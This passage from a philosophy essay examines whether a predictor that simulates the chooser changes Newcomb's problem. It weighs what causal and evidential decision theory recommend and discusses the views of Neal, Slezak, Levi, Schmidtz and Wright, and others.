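Here p is the probability that you one-box. The predictor who tosses a coin and simulates you only on tails has this dependence function, and a predictor who estimates p from a questionnaire might have it too. The formal problem is the same for both, but with a million dollars in the opaque box, CDT recommends taking one box against the first predictor and both boxes against the second.

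Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not contain enough information to determine what ordinary CDT would recommend. It leaves out what an agent would observe in each situation. A follower of CDT needs this information to work out which situations she might be in, since she might learn from a visible mark, such as a blue wall, whether she is simulated. The omission suits their aim of finding out whether some set of self-locating beliefs would make the best advance plan acceptable under CDT.

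The formal definition holds little fixed, as one of their examples shows. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and must choose on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times, in which case Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

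Theodora would behave this way if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite, so Cooper and colleagues model her as doing that. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 probability of being simulated. Dorothea's best plan, cooperating with probability of about 0.88, can now be permissible under CDT. Its expected payoff is about 2.19, compared with 2.08 if she always defects.

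But Theodora hasn't simulated anybody. If Dorothea knows this and knows who she is, then under ordinary CDT she should defect, which gains her 2 whatever her sister does. The probability of 6/7 isn't an estimate of anything in the story either. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can always add a simulation whose result nobody uses. With one extra simulation at each awakening, the probability would be 8/9, and the same policies would still be acceptable under CDT. Their method can replace a twin with a set of simulations without changing the payoffs or the dependence function, but it does change what Dorothea should think her choice may cause.

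### The same beliefs about what the act can cause

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a Newcomb problem. Under condition (f), participants start to deliberate only after the predictor has filled the boxes, so their deliberation can't affect the contents. Under condition (j), they believe they know everything about the setup except the prediction, and their evidence is so strong that they ignore the possibility of a mistake. A participant who meets both conditions is sure that her choice can't affect what is in the boxes. A participant who may be simulated can't be sure of this, because if she is, the predictor hasn't filled the real boxes yet.

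One could argue that she still meets condition (j), because she knows the whole setup: that there are two choosers, when each decides, and what each decision causes. She lacks only a self-locating belief, like Perry's professor before he realised that the meeting was starting. But this reading doesn't help someone who wants to keep the causal beliefs the same, because CDT evaluates what would follow from *this* choice, and she doesn't know whether this choice comes before or after the predictor fills the box.

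Neal compares his conditions with two other lists, both published in 2018. One, by the philosopher James Joyce, has five conditions. Two of them require the predictor to examine the participant's brain state, which Neal thinks is too restrictive. He matches the other three with his own conditions about when the predictor fills the boxes, how accurate she is, and whether participants are free to reconsider, but he doesn't match any of them with (f) or (j). If Neal's comparison is right, a predictor who scanned your brain and then simulated you could satisfy Joyce's list.

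José Luis Bermúdez, who wrote the other list, emphasised that EDT and CDT must recommend different choices for a case to qualify. They recommend the same choice to a chooser who may be simulated and who cares about the real chooser's money, so her case doesn't qualify. Bermúdez also challenged other philosophers to describe a case that meets his conditions and to explain convincingly how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires. The possibility of simulation explains those probabilities well, but it also removes the conflict between EDT and CDT.

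In Nozick's story, your choice is a sign of what is in the box but has no influence on it. Usually the two go together, and CDT and EDT conflict here because they disagree about which should guide you. Once you think you may be the simulated chooser, your choice is both a sign of the contents and a possible cause of them, so you can one-box without taking a side. Explaining the conflict this way is more useful than simply defining a Newcomb problem as one where the theories conflict, because that definition rules out CDT ever recommending one-boxing in such a problem.

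This is the best argument that the problem has changed. Leslie (1991) similarly argues that there would be no paradox if we knew that taking one box caused the earlier prediction that we would. Simulation needs no such backward causation. The chooser only suspects that her choice affects the prediction, but that suspicion gives her the same ordinary kind of reason to take one box.

A dispute about Pollock's gene story supports the argument. Pollock claimed that people who learned which variant they carried should take both boxes whichever it was, and that people who haven't been tested should therefore take both too. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT whom Neal quotes, replied that you face different problems before and after testing, because you regard your choice as a sign of what is in the box only before the test.

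The boxes, the payoffs and the predictor stay the same, so Ahmed's reply works only if new information can change the problem. A follower of CDT can use the same reply. Learning that the predictor simulates people changes what she thinks her choice may cause, just as the test changes what Ahmed's chooser thinks her choice indicates. Since EDT depends on what acts indicate and CDT on what they cause, a fair test of the two theories has to hold both constant. By that standard, the possibility of being simulated makes it a different decision problem.

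(Selfish choosers are an exception, since CDT and EDT give them conflicting advice whether or not they may be simulated.)

### The same story with its gaps filled in

Nozick never explained how the predictor works, so anyone who thinks hard about the story has to supply an explanation. The best argument that the problem hasn't changed is that simulation is a reasonable one to supply. The chooser learns that the predictor is almost never wrong, decides that simulation is the most likely explanation, and then realises that she may be the simulation. She infers this from the story without adding a premise. Neal's condition (j) explicitly allows participants to know something about the predictor's method.

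This argument is compatible with Nozick's claim that the choice doesn't influence what is in the box. The claim is true of the real chooser, but the person in front of the boxes doesn't know whether she is the real chooser.

That keeps what Nozick wrote true but defeats its purpose. He stipulated that there was no influence so that the chooser could rely on that fact in her reasoning, and a chooser who may be simulated can't. Simulation is therefore a fair way to complete the story if we want to know what a person in it should do, but it removes the feature that made the story a test of CDT.

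Schmidtz and Wright show how much the advice can depend on the details we add to Newcomb's problem. Suppose you are walking out the door with the opaque box under your arm when someone runs up and offers you $1,000. Nobody thinks you should refuse. Now suppose the box is on a stage at the far end of an auditorium, you can hear someone thumping underneath, and the predictor works part-time as a stage magician. It would then be rash to bet a million dollars on Nozick's assurance that you can't affect the contents.

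They also describe a predictor who is never wrong. She has no million dollars and never puts anything in the opaque box. Someone explains this to every participant, so everyone takes both boxes, as predicted. The choice has no influence in this version, as stipulated, but nobody takes only one box, so we have no record of how well she predicts one-boxers. The magician's version is faulty because it gives the chooser a reason to doubt the stipulation. Simulation gives the chooser a reason to doubt it too, but it also explains why the predictor is right about both one-boxers and two-boxers.

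Schmidtz and Wright conclude that a person has to judge the causal structure before applying a decision theory, and they compare Newcomb's problem to an incompleteness theorem for decision theory. These claims go further than their examples support. Under Lewis's formula, a follower of CDT can give each possible causal structure a probability and include them all in the calculation, so she doesn't have to decide which one is right.

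A Newcomb story that doesn't say how the predictor works is a poor test of CDT, even when the predictor is only moderately accurate. Suppose the chooser thinks there is a 1% chance that a conscious simulation of her exists. Halfing then gives her a 0.5% probability of being that simulation, and under CDT her expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is $4,005. Anyone who wants her to take both boxes has to say how the predictor works, or at least give her good reason to dismiss simulation.

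### Whether the original story describes a problem at all

The discussion so far assumes that there was a definite problem for simulation to change, which some writers deny. Levi (1978) raised an early objection in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean only that most predictions are correct, which leaves the right choice open. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. She is right 99% of the time, but the million is never there, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

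Schmidtz and Wright mention another ambiguity that Levi noticed. "Right 90% of the time" could mean that 90% of the people she predicts will one-box do so, rather than that she correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers. Suppose she predicts one-boxing for 100 people and two-boxing for 900, and is right about 90% of each group. Then 90 people from each group one-box, and only half of those 180 find the million.

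Neal responds by stating the predictor's accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both. This removes the ambiguity about numbers but doesn't specify how the predictor works. A predictor who is right about 99% of each group could be using simulation or a questionnaire.

Neal reports that David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2011 that Newcomb's problem has two incompatible readings. In one, the prediction tracks your choice with high accuracy, while in the other the two are statistically independent. One-boxing is best in the first and two-boxing in the second, so one-boxers and two-boxers would be playing different games.

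Neal objects that the second reading discards the predictor's skill, which is the point of the story. It also misdescribes most two-boxers, who accept the correlation and deny only that the choice influences the prediction. So the disagreement remains after we have stated all the probabilities. Simulation does give us two different games, but they differ in what the chooser may be able to cause.

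Others think the story describes an impossible situation. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation could satisfy everything we naturally take the story to require. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) claim to find a hidden regress, because your choice takes place in circumstances that include a prediction of that same choice in those same circumstances.

The example of a simulating predictor is a good reply to the charge of regress. She has to find out what you would do in front of two boxes, one of them closed, so she can show a simulated chooser the same scene and watch. The simulated chooser can't see into the closed box, so she doesn't need to simulate another predictor to fill it, and the procedure ends after one simulation.

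Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, would object that this reply changes the story. He thinks philosophers have wasted decades looking for a plausible cause of the predictor's success, because the link between choice and prediction is supposed to be mysterious and anyone who explains it has avoided the puzzle. He says that explaining it by a common cause unfairly favours two-boxing, and he would presumably say that simulation unfairly favours one-boxing.

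In his view, the story contains a hidden contradiction like the one in "this sentence is false". You try to choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and she predicts whatever you choose, so you are trying to choose the opposite of what you choose. He calls the problem a Prisoner's Dilemma played against yourself. If so, it is a mistake to argue over whether CDT or EDT gives the right choice, because there isn't one.

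But the contradiction requires a predictor who can't be wrong and a chooser who can respond to the forecast. Slezak's predictor is right only 95% of the time, and the opaque box hides her forecast. The contradiction arises only when both boxes are transparent. As Neal notes, some people might take one box if they saw that the big one was empty and both if they saw that it was full, so no forecast about them could be correct.

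Slezak also proposes an experiment that is hard to reconcile with his refusal to look for causes. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before people are aware of deciding to act. A computer could detect this activity and put the million in the box, or leave the box empty, just before the conscious choice. Neal considers it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. The experiment also has a causal difficulty, because nearly all of the person's thinking happens before the computer acts and so can influence what it does. As with simulation, the prediction is accurate because some of the relevant thinking comes before it.

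### Testing Neal's dilemma

If we read condition (j) strictly, a predictor who uses conscious simulations breaks the rules. Neal thinks nothing else could make predictions about people nearly perfect, so Newcomb problems with nearly perfect predictors are then impossible. If we allow simulation, such problems are possible, at least in imagination, and CDT recommends taking one box in them. The strict reading leads to a limited version of Mackie's view, in which the story can include extreme accuracy or a chooser who is certain she has no influence, but not both. Mackie thought no version of the story worked, whereas Neal thinks it is coherent with a less accurate predictor.

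The predictor could avoid the dilemma by choosing participants who are easy to predict. Condition (b) allows a limited group, as long as it includes some people who make each choice and some who think carefully. She could invite only philosophers who have published a defence of one-boxing or two-boxing. By reading their articles, she might predict nearly all of their choices correctly without simulating anyone.

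But the philosophers know what they have published, so a lifelong two-boxer who guesses the method can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, as Cassandra's contestant did. This violates condition (k), under which nothing she knows about herself should change how much she trusts the prediction. It would be hard to keep such people from guessing the method, so this attempt does not resolve Neal's dilemma.

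The dilemma is weaker where it depends on the simulation being conscious. A chooser who knew that the simulation was not conscious would satisfy condition (j) even if the predictor was nearly perfect, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Anyone who rejects Neal's functionalism can therefore accept a nearly perfect Newcomb problem of the traditional kind, and so can anyone who thinks the simulated chooser would be selfish.

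### Newcomb's problem as evidence against causal decision theory

A defender of CDT can use either side of the dilemma, but not both. If she says that simulation breaks the rules, she can dismiss intuitions about nearly perfect predictors, because those intuitions concern a case whose conditions conflict, but she can't also claim that CDT wins the million in Newcomb's problem. If she accepts simulation, she can claim that, but she has to admit that CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's method. She still has to defend taking both boxes when the predictor uses a questionnaire.

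Either way, if Neal is right about accuracy and consciousness, critics of CDT can no longer use the nearly perfect predictor as evidence against it. A critic who thinks the problem is unchanged also has to accept that CDT gives the recommended answer in some versions of it, so the problem is no longer a single counterexample.

If Slezak were right that Newcomb's problem has no correct answer, the problem couldn't count against CDT, and one-boxers' winnings couldn't count in favour of EDT. His argument is about a predictor whose success has no ordinary explanation, so it wouldn't apply to a case in which we know roughly why the predictions succeed.

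Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, food, reading and much else. Some of these differences correlate with attitudes to Newcomb's problem. A predictor uses ordinary information about the residents, perhaps from church membership lists or library records, and is right 80% of the time. You live there, but you don't know what information she uses or how it relates to your choice. She doesn't run a conscious simulation of you, so you can be sure that the boxes are already filled.

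You might still suspect that you are an unusual case. In Neal's example, predictions are 70% accurate overall, and you know you have a trait that only a fifth of the population shares. You should then give the prediction a 56% chance of being right. Strictly, this violates condition (k), but 56% is still well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

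In the town, one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. Neal thinks you should take both boxes. He argues that if you knew which causes connected your choice with the prediction, you would see that taking both was better, whatever those causes were, so you should take both even without knowing them. Ahmed's reply to Pollock also applies here, because learning those causes could change what your choice tells you about the box. A critic who thinks two-boxers' lower winnings count against CDT can make that old complaint about this case, and CDT's defenders can't answer it by appealing to the possibility of being simulated.
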